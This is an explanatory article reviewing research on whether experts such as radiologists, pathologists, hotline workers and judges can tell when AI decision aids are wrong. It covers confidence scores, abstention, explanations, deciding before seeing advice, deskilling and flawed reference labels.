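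Like the court records, this second measure lacks outcomes for some cases. Nobody investigated the families who were screened out, so nobody knows how many of them needed help. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because judges received similar cases and some released nearly everyone, but De-Arteaga and colleagues had no comparable way to estimate how many families in need the workers missed.

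### Did the workers notice the errors?

The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. A worker who ignored the tool and decided from the call and the family's records would tend to screen in families with a history of serious problems, whatever score the tool displayed. Those families would also tend to have high recalculated scores, so the results would look much like those observed even if the worker had never doubted the tool.

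After the tool arrived, the workers still screened in about 45% of calls, but they chose different ones. For families in the highest-risk group by the recalculated score, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%. So the score influenced the workers, but they still departed from it when the other evidence was strong enough, which is close to what a sensible decision-maker would do even without suspecting that the software was broken.

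The recalculated scores may also favour the workers slightly. Records change as a case develops, for example when officials identify a different adult as the suspected abuser. A score calculated afterwards could include information that the worker had learned from the call but that was not available to the original software.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the original records was important. The tool could wrongly treat a family's history as blank, but workers could read that history in the file. These workers had also learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people who had always worked with a score would do as well.

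### What separates the hotline from the courtroom

Judges and hotline workers both had contextual information that the software lacked, so access to it can't explain the difference between them. Most of the judges used this information badly. The better judges and the hotline workers seem to have responded to facts relevant to the risk, while the worse judges were swayed by things like an out-of-state address.

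The errors were different too. At the hotline, the software often used incorrect information, which a worker could correct by checking the file. When a family's long record of abuse shows up as zero, that is a bit like the broken leg that should overrule a formula. The bail algorithm's information was usually correct, so a judge who disagreed with it was making a rival prediction about what a defendant would do in the coming months, and could not check a file to see which prediction was right.

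An error in an uncertain prediction may go undetected until it is too late. Bird experts could find the right answer in the photograph, and the AI's own examples sometimes revealed its mistake. The pathologists were somewhere in between. They could see the tumour cells and which ones the AI had marked, but counting cells by hand takes too long for routine work, so they had to compare one rough impression with another.

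Researchers also used the two sets of records to answer different questions, which may make the hotline workers look better than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions on wrong scores with decisions on right ones. They did not test whether the workers' overrides improved on a tool that was working properly, and most judges failed that test. Workers screened in about 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores and dismissed a third of the cases that needed a supervisor's approval. Many of those overrides had nothing to do with the fault, and nobody knows how many were good.

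Mammogram readers did worst when the AI missed a cancer, because nothing prompted them to look. The hotline workers, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Every hotline case began with a caller describing what was wrong, so the worker had a reason for concern that did not depend on the software.

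## What helps experts see when the AI is wrong?

Experts are most likely to notice that an AI is wrong when they can check its answer against something else. Confidence scores can also help if they tend to be low when the AI is wrong. Several other remedies mostly change how often people follow the AI, whether its advice is right or wrong.

A remedy improves discernment if, for example, people reject more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its right answers. If they accept more of both, the remedy has probably just raised their threshold for overriding the AI.

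### Showing how sure the AI is

Many AI systems can give a confidence score with each answer, such as an 85% probability that a scan shows cancer. If the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong, the scores, unlike a general warning, can help people decide which answers to doubt.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, ran an experiment with 272 people recruited online. Participants saw facts about a person, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus. Everyone except a control group had advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answers, some also learned its overall accuracy, and some saw its confidence in each answer.

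The table shows rates for a typical participant, estimated from the published statistical models, along with each group's average score.

| What people saw | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 7% | 26% | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 6% | 21% | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 4% | 28% | 82.5% |

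Learning the AI's overall accuracy made people accept more of its right advice and apparently more of its wrong advice too, although the second increase could be chance. When people saw the AI's confidence in each answer, they rejected right advice roughly half as often and wrong advice about as often as before, so they were better at telling the two apart. When an AI is right 80% of the time, people must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for their overrides to help. The ratio was about seven in the group that saw the AI's confidence in each answer and below four in the other two groups.

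But the figure for wrong advice combines two opposite effects. The researchers chose cases so that the AI's confidence was low for half of its errors and high for the other half. When the AI was wrong and unsure, people who saw its confidence followed it about 50% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw only its answer. When it was wrong and confident, they followed it about 94% of the time, compared with 84%. Showing confidence scores therefore increases over-reliance when the AI is confidently wrong, and could make people worse at catching errors overall if the AI makes most of its errors confidently.

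A fourth group saw how accurate the AI had been for similar people. These figures came from a second, simpler model trained to predict the AI's mistakes. This group showed the same pattern, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw confidence scores.

People with more knowledge of a subject may use such scores differently. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people online to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's ranked suggestions. About half of the participants also saw the AI's probability for each suggestion, shown as a number and a coloured bar.

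With the AI's help, the people who saw probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. The AI's first suggestion was right 59% of the time, so people could have been more accurate simply by choosing it more often. Most of the improvement was on plants, which the participants knew less about.

Among people who did not see the probabilities, those who rated their own knowledge of animals highly were more confident in their answers. Among people who did see them, confidence was about the same at every level of self-rated knowledge. Seeing the probabilities seems to have lowered confidence among people who rated their knowledge highly and raised it among those who rated it low. This probably improved self-calibration, because people who rated their knowledge highly were not reliably more accurate. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that people who know little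 treat the AI as an expert, while those who know more treat it as a second opinion. However, few if any of the participants were experts, and the drop in confidence did not make those who rated their knowledge highly detectably more accurate.

### Why a reliable confidence score may not settle a disagreement

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. A well-calibrated score can still mislead an expert about a particular patient.

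Suppose an AI flags 1,000 patients' mammograms as cancer, each with 80% confidence, and 800 of the patients have cancer, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But 100 of the patients once had surgery on the flagged breast, and the AI, which has no access to their histories, often mistakes their scars for tumours. Only 5 of these 100 patients have cancer, compared with 795 of the other 900. A radiologist who knows about the surgery should therefore put these patients' chance of cancer at 5%, rather than the 80% the AI shows.

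The AI's confidence score also leaves out how likely the expert is to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that people should rely on an AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, and on themselves otherwise. Suppose two radiologists disagree with an AI that is 80% confident in its reading of a scan. One of them reads scans like this correctly 95% of the time and the other 65% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the first should keep their own answer and the second should switch to the AI's. To choose correctly, each needs an accurate sense of how often they are right, as well as a reliable score from the AI.

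Even a radiologist who knew both figures would have to judge how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tended to count the same evidence twice, and a calibrated probability would not prevent that mistake.

### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

Designers can also make an AI give no advice when it is unsure. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, but on only 60 of the 100 it is least sure about. If it gives no answer for those 100, it will be right on 840 of the remaining 900, or 93%. Experts would then have reason to accept its advice more readily. For their overrides to correct as many errors as they introduce, they would have to be 14 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, up from 9 times.

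Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a system. They analysed the decisions of 455 people recruited online, who each answered eight questions about personal finance, such as how to manage a debt. Each question had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, usually saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

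One group got AI advice on every question. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of questions 3 to 6, chosen at random, they saw "No advice available." On the last two questions, the AI advised everyone and always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often people switched to that option.

| | The AI always advised | The AI sometimes declined |
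|---|---|---|
| **People who rated their financial skill highest (115)** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else (340)** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI declined to advise on some cases, the self-described experts accepted more of its remaining advice. The others may have accepted slightly less, but that drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

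Among the self-described experts, having the AI sometimes decline to advise seems to have stopped acceptance of its advice from falling. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later if the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% if it sometimes declined. This comparison is based on only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's opinion with their own. The self-described experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6 otherwise. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point rise in acceptance.

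The experiment can't show whether withholding some advice helps people tell good advice from bad, because all of the AI's advice was good, so accepting more of it could not hurt. People who became equally receptive to an AI that made mistakes might accept more of those mistakes too. Self-rated skill also isn't the same as expertise, and participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded. The results do suggest that withholding some advice could reduce under-reliance among confident people, if the remaining advice is good enough.

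### Explanations that let people check an answer

An AI can also explain its answer, for example by highlighting part of an image or listing the facts that influenced the answer most. Fok and Weld argue that even an accurate explanation of how the AI reached its answer improves decisions only if it helps people verify that answer.

They illustrate this with a maze. Suppose an AI says there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much faster than searching for a route. The person can therefore benefit from the AI even if it is often wrong. If the path does cross a wall, though, another path might still work.

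Most explanations are less useful than that. An AI might classify a film review as positive and highlight the words "wowed me", which did influence its answer. But if the review ends by calling the film terrible, the highlighted words alone would not reveal the mistake.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five results with verifiable answers also came from maze solving and question answering, not medicine.

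Even an explanation that doesn't let experts verify an AI's answer can expose an obvious flaw. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But when an AI is wrong for a plausible reason, its explanation makes the error more convincing. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and an expert who notices this may reject the correct answer. The bird experts tested by Morrison and colleagues may have done this when the AI's example photographs did not match its correct answer.

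People also need enough knowledge to carry out the check. Almost anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall, but it takes training to recognise that a marked spot on a brain scan is a harmless loop in an artery. This supports the claim that expertise makes distrust more useful, because an expert can use an explanation to test the AI's answer, while a novice may only be able to take it as a reason to believe the answer. Expertise helps less when the answer depends on what someone will do in the future, as in bail decisions.

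### Do explanations help doctors?

Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations in a randomised trial in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

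The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and the AI's help improved their accuracy with or without explanations, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. But the researchers included three cases in which the AI was systematically biased, and explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from this bias, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour points out in that article that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the AI. A doctor may know a lot about pneumonia and still not recognise from a highlighted image that the AI has used the wrong evidence.

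*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood, Saria and others, 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* reports that 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, interpreted chest X-rays with an AI's advice. A local explanation marked the area of the X-ray that supported the AI's answer, while a global explanation showed similar X-rays from earlier patients.

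The physicians showed more of what the researchers call simple trust when the explanation was local, such as a box around part of an X-ray. This was true of both radiologists and other physicians, whether the advice was right or wrong. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but it suggests that such a box can make both right and wrong advice more persuasive. The kind of explanation also affected how accurately the physicians diagnosed, but had no clear effect on how useful they thought the AI was. Asking physicians which explanations they find useful may therefore not reveal which ones change their decisions.

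In these local explanations, the boxes were also more precise when the AI was 80% to 94% confident than when it was 65% to 79% confident, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The researchers did this to imitate a real system. In practice, a neat box around the wrong spot could make a confident error even more convincing.

A box lets a radiologist examine the marked area, but that checks only part of the diagnosis. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study, found this limit when it interviewed radiologists about an AI that judged how far cancers had spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions and notice when the AI had made a mistake about one, but it didn't let them check how the AI had combined the lesions into an overall stage. They most trusted the explanation that best matched their own clinical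 reasoning. Interviews can't show how many errors each explanation would help radiologists catch.

Matching an expert's reasoning can make an AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* examined cases where clinicians and an AI reached the same diagnosis. The clinicians trusted the AI very slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs (a correlation of 0.087). But their reasons would also overlap if both had misread the same feature, so the overlap would not warn the clinician that both were wrong.

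Many studies of explanations measure trust, which is poor evidence of whether experts can tell when the AI is wrong. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Trust can also fall while decisions improve. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions, but clinicians' average trust was lower for an AI that listed each symptom's influence than for a standard scoring rule (4.6 compared with 4.95).

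*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested only correct advice, so its results can't establish whether explanations help physicians notice when the AI is wrong. Marking the relevant part of the X-ray may have improved accuracy by helping physicians with less training see what they had missed, or by making them more willing to believe whatever the AI said. Only a test that included some wrong advice could distinguish between these possibilities.

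### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some researchers suggest that people should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fok and Weld call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think about each case themselves.

Examining a scan before seeing the AI's answer should help most when the AI misses something. If radiologists have already searched the whole mammogram, an AI that marks nothing can't lead them to cut the search short. They also learn whether they disagree with the AI. A disagreement is a sign that the radiologist or the AI has made a mistake, but it doesn't show which. Some of the prostate radiologists studied by Chen and colleagues found a cancer before they saw the AI's answer and then accepted its all-clear.

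People who decide first may also become reluctant to change their minds, as the prostate radiologists seemed to be. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found something similar among 51 Hungarian high-school students who looked for signs of arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In one session, the students ticked the features they could see and gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a heat map.

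According to the dataset's public labels, the students corrected 184 wrong answers after seeing the AI's advice and abandoned 59 right ones. Assuming they nearly always changed to the AI's answer, they switched in about 27% of disagreements where the AI was right and 14% where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but like the radiologists, they rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. Their final answers were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

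Ticking off features first did not make the students better at diagnosis. They were right 60.4% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, the same as in a separate session without AI. Deciding first therefore seems to preserve a person's own judgment without improving it, which is more valuable for an expert than for a student.

Whenever participants in these two experiments had the AI's help, they made their own decision before seeing its advice, so neither experiment can show how they would have done if they had seen it immediately. The think-aloud study by Jussupow and colleagues gives a hint, since novice physicians who saw the advice last ignored it more often. Ignoring advice more often would reduce over-reliance but could increase under-reliance. Deciding first also takes time and effort, as Fok and Weld note of cognitive forcing in general. A busy radiologist might respond by making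 the first decision carelessly.

### Why experience may not teach experts an AI's weak spots

An expert who uses the same AI for years might develop a feeling for when it is wrong. Two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, studied when such feelings can be trusted. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgment, and Klein for studying experts such as firefighters, whose quick decisions were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough to learn and people get enough practice with timely, clear feedback.

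An AI's errors may not follow a pattern that an expert can see. A radiologist could learn that a system does badly on mammograms of dense breasts, but not that it does badly on scans with a faint feature that people don't notice. When the hospital updates the software, new weaknesses may also replace the old ones.

Physicians also often get no feedback on whether their diagnoses were right, according to research cited by Wolczynski and colleagues. A biopsy may soon show that an alarm was false, but a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed may be found only years later, perhaps at another hospital.

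Learning is even slower when errors are rare. In the earlier aneurysm example, a radiologist would have to read about 10,000 scans to encounter ten aneurysms that the AI had missed. The radiologist would also have to discover each miss and notice what they had in common.

The type of feedback also matters. Showing the prostate radiologists a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's made little difference, but the quiz players studied by Gor and colleagues got better at choosing between AIs as they saw which questions each one got right or wrong.

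Even immediate feedback on every case may not be enough. All the participants in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues learned after each answer whether it was right, including during practice. Those who saw only the AI's predictions still followed about three quarters of its wrong advice. The feedback did not teach them to recognise most of the errors, though the experiment can't show how much it helped because every group received it. The AI made only ten errors in the fifty cases, which gave participants little to learn from. A display of the AI's accuracy on similar cases, like the one the fourth group saw, could help people learn when the AI tends to be wrong without years of practice.

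Seeing an AI make errors may also not lead people to check it better. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked an AI's labels on ten tables of emissions data. Errors in the first three tables made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the other seven, and neither did offering extra pay to the best performers. Attitudes toward AI seemed to matter more. People who liked AI more left more of its errors uncorrected, while those who liked it less were more accurate overall. General wariness went with better decisions here, perhaps because people could check the labels against the table in front of them. But more than half of the participants did not answer the questions about attitudes, and the researchers measured attitudes without trying to change them, so something else may explain the difference.

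### When the answer key is wrong

Feedback helps only if it is correct, and an AI can influence the answers that people later use to judge it. Researchers often create reference labels by asking people to review an AI's suggestions, which is faster than labelling every case from scratch. If the reviewers accept some of the AI's errors, those errors are then counted as correct answers.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how much an AI's score can rise when it is graded against labels from people who have seen its suggestions. People assigned 20 kinds of label to 200 quotations, some without help and others with suggestions from an AI. The researchers then compared the language model GPT-4's answers with the majority's labels, using F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked without AI and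 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions had clearly pulled people towards the model's answers, though the lower score isn't necessarily the true one, because the labels were partly a matter of opinion.

Labels like these could make a good expert look bad. In the earlier calculation, the radiologist's overrides corrected 60 of an AI's 100 errors and caused 45 new ones, a net gain of 15 right answers. If the people who made the reference labels had accepted half of the AI's errors, then on average 30 of the radiologist's 60 corrections would count as mistakes. The radiologist would be recorded as correcting 30 errors and causing 75, a net loss of 45. A radiologist who learned from this feedback would stop overriding the AI in many of the cases where it was wrong.

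Labels can cause similar problems even when no AI helped to make them. In their study of knee X-rays, Baltay and colleagues trained their AI on labels from the same public collection that supplied the 50 test images. They then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade those images again. The panel judged 23 too ambiguous to classify and found arthritis in 5 that the public labels listed as healthy.

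The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public labels. Accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% on the 27 images that the panel considered clear, scored against the panel's grades, and this increase was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images, where the AI moved students towards the public label. With the AI's help, students still did worse than the AI alone by the public labels (65.3% against 70%), but they did slightly better than it by the panel's grades on the clear images (80.8% against 77.8%).

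Using the panel's grades instead of the public labels changed which decisions counted as over-reliance. For two of the five disputed knees, the AI had agreed with the public label that there was no arthritis. Students accepted this answer 51 times, which counted as appropriate reliance by the public labels but over-reliance by the panel's grades. For the other three, the AI had found arthritis, and 101 decisions to agree with it changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. The panel may also have been wrong, since its members often gave different grades before they discussed the images and tended to see more arthritis than the people who made the public labels.

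## Does expert distrust stay useful as AI gets better?

Expert distrust can stay useful as AI gets better, but only if experts act on it less often. The override condition gets harder to meet as errors become rarer, so an expert whose discernment and habits stay the same will go from improving the AI's decisions to making them worse.

The table follows the radiologist from the earlier example, who has a d-prime of 1.9, through 1,000 scans with increasingly accurate AIs.

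| How often the AI is right | Net effect of overriding 60% of its errors and 5% of its right answers | Best possible net effect | Overrides needed for the best effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +15 | +26 | 58 |
| 95% | −18 | +8 | 20 |
| 98% | −37 | about +1 | 4 |
| 99% | −44 | less than +1 | 1 |

With the two most accurate AIs, the radiologist would have to override so rarely that a hospital would struggle to tell from its records whether the overrides helped.

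These figures depend on the assumption that the AI's remaining errors are as easy to notice as its old ones. They could be easier to notice if the AI now fails mainly when it lacks information, such as the fact that an operation left a scar, or harder if it fails mainly on images that mislead everyone.

### When pathologists and the AI make the same mistakes

A trial with a very accurate AI found many shared errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists at one institution diagnose 658 cases from tissue slides. The tasks included telling benign tissue from cancer during an operation and working out where a tumour had started. Each pathologist diagnosed every case once with the AI's answer and once without it, at least four weeks apart.

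The AI was right on 97.7% of the cases. The pathologists were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% with the AI. The published counts allow a full breakdown of the 5,264 readings with the AI.

| The pathologist's diagnosis | The AI was right (5,144 readings) | The AI was wrong (120 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone and with the AI** | 4,327 | 22 |
| **Wrong alone, right with the AI** | 473 | 4 |
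| **Right alone, wrong with the AI** | 20 | 12 |
| **Wrong alone and with the AI** | 324 | 82 |

Altogether, 477 diagnoses improved and 32 got worse. When the AI was wrong, the pathologists' final answer matched its wrong answer in 93 of 120 readings. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in only 12 the pathologist had been right. The researchers' description of this as adopting the AI's error 77.5% of the time can therefore make automation bias look more severe than it was.

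The pathologists working alone were right in 84.5% of readings when the AI was right, but in only 28% when it was wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right in most readings in both groups. Some slides evidently misled both the pathologists and the AI, so the pathologists had little reason to doubt it.

The 12 spoiled diagnoses still matter because they are about a third of the 34 in which the pathologist could have corrected the AI. Some might have changed anyway, because people don't always give the same answer a month later. The 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each seen by eight people, so a few unusual slides could have produced much of this result.

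Few of the pathologists' errors came from following wrong advice. When they used the AI, they corrected 26 of its errors but gave a wrong answer in 344 readings where it was right. They were about 3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but would have had to be about 43 times as likely to match the AI's accuracy. Even the most accurate pathologist, who was right 96.5% of the time with the AI, did worse than the AI alone.

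Showing the pathologists the AI's confidence might have helped. They did not see it, and all 15 of the AI's errors were in the third of cases where it was least confident. In the other two thirds, the AI was always right, but the pathologists still gave about 190 wrong answers. If the AI had decided those cases alone and the pathologists had answered the rest as they did, about 95% of all diagnoses would have been right. However, the researchers grouped the cases this way after the trial, and 15 errors are too few to show that the AI is safe whenever it is confident.

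### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

People with an AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. The gain over people alone was 0.64 standard deviations, and the shortfall against the better of the two was 0.23.

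People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

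At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these cases, and someone who rarely changes their answers will score about the same with an AI as without it. If they were already better than the AI, a few good changes are enough to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's, but if the AI was much better, they have to defer to it very often just to match it.

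*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no average loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss appears again in an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. All of the experiments used generative AI. People working with the AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

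The second figure is less certain because only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 when the most unusual experiments are excluded. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, looked at seven sets of medical decisions, most of them made with a simulated AI. In three sets, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and when clinicians kept their own answer against the AI's, they were wrong more often than right.

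The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a stronger AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the clinicians were quite willing to disagree with the AI. In those four sets, when a clinician was wrong and the AI was right, the clinician kept the wrong answer between 59% and 84% of the time, as though the AI were the less accurate of the two.

### When the AI is right and the experts are wrong

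An expert who disagrees with a very accurate AI has probably made a mistake. Suppose a physicist solves 90% of problems correctly, an AI solves 98% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the physicist is right only about 15% of the time.

For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists in theoretical physics supplied 50 unpublished problems along with their own solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and other physicists considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and run its own calculations.

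The researchers initially marked several more of the AI's answers wrong. After looking more closely and consulting the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The corrected solutions showed that the AI had been right in every case.

Yet the distrust was useful, because it led someone to recheck the calculations and find the mistakes, which turned out to be human. Overriding the AI would have been wrong, but checking was worthwhile. Checking works well in physics, where an expert can go through a calculation line by line, but a pathologist who looks again at an ambiguous slide may just form the same impression.

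A larger audit suggests that mistakes in answer keys are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review AI answers that had been marked wrong on six sets of physics questions. On the three sets drawn from existing exercises and exams, only 4 of 152 such answers were actually wrong. Many of the rest were marked wrong because of flaws in automatic grading programs, one of which gave no credit for a correct formula written in a different form. Others were marked wrong because of faulty questions or incorrect reference solutions, including some written by experts.

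Both groups of researchers looked for mistakes where the AI and the answer key disagreed. If an expert and the AI had made the same mistake, the AI's answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to check it. As AI improves, checking disagreements may therefore become a good way to find human errors while revealing little about the errors that people and AI share.

### Do experts lose skill when they work with AI?

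Experts who come to rely on an AI may get worse at the task, and therefore worse at noticing the AI's errors. If the radiologist's d-prime fell even modestly, from 1.9 to 1.5, they could add at most 2 or 3 right answers per 1,000 scans to an AI that is right on 95% of them, down from about 8.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI that points out growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

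The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This 6-point drop has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained when the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex.

According to Scientific American, the researchers think continuous exposure to AI tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. That seems more likely than doctors forgetting in three months what they had practised for decades. If attention is the problem, it may also be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

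But the AI may not have caused the drop. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, and Sánchez adds that seasonal variation could play a part.

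Other measures in the study suggest less harm. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after, at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. The doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the drop was mainly in how often doctors found any adenoma at all. The drop appeared in all four centres, though The Hospitalist reports that its size varied greatly between them.

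A later study in Norway did not find a loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimetres across.

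| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the AI. After accounting for differences between patients and doctors, the researchers detected no change in either group's performance from before to afterwards. The result for experienced doctors makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but is still compatible with a drop from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so that group's result is weaker than the total suggests.

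The two studies also differed in when the doctors used AI, which might matter. The Polish doctors alternated between days with the AI and days without it, and on days without it they might have missed the prompts they were used to. The Norwegian doctors used an AI for one long period and then stopped.

Together, the two studies are fairly weak evidence that a few months with an AI harms experienced doctors. They provide little evidence about doctors who use one for ten years or learn the job with one. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, but the ability to find a growth unaided is relevant because doctors need it to catch what the AI misses.

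### The case for keeping experts as checkers

One response to better AI is to keep an expert checking its work. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, assumes that a person can do this. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that this requirement covers diagnostic AI. Gitau argues that hospitals must maintain the expertise of the people who oversee an AI, because a pathologist who no longer examines many routine samples may lose the ability to recognise when it is wrong.

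The best argument for having experts check AI is that people and AI make different mistakes. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, interviewed by Knowable Magazine, imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans when radiologists find 90%. He expects radiologists to find some of the 5% that the AI misses. Of every 5 nodules the AI missed, a radiologist would find 4 or 5 if the radiologist's misses were unrelated to the AI's, but only 1 or 2 if they overlapped as much as the errors in the lung pathology trial. Each nodule found could still be an early cancer.

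An AI that is right 98% of the time overall may be much less accurate in some situations. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at a technology company, gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. On those scans, an expert needs to be only a little over twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for the overrides to improve accuracy. A radiologist can see when an image is blurred, so they can be suspicious of the AI on those scans and accept nearly all its other answers.

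This requires training, which many doctors lack. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no training about AI, and 11% said they had received a lot.

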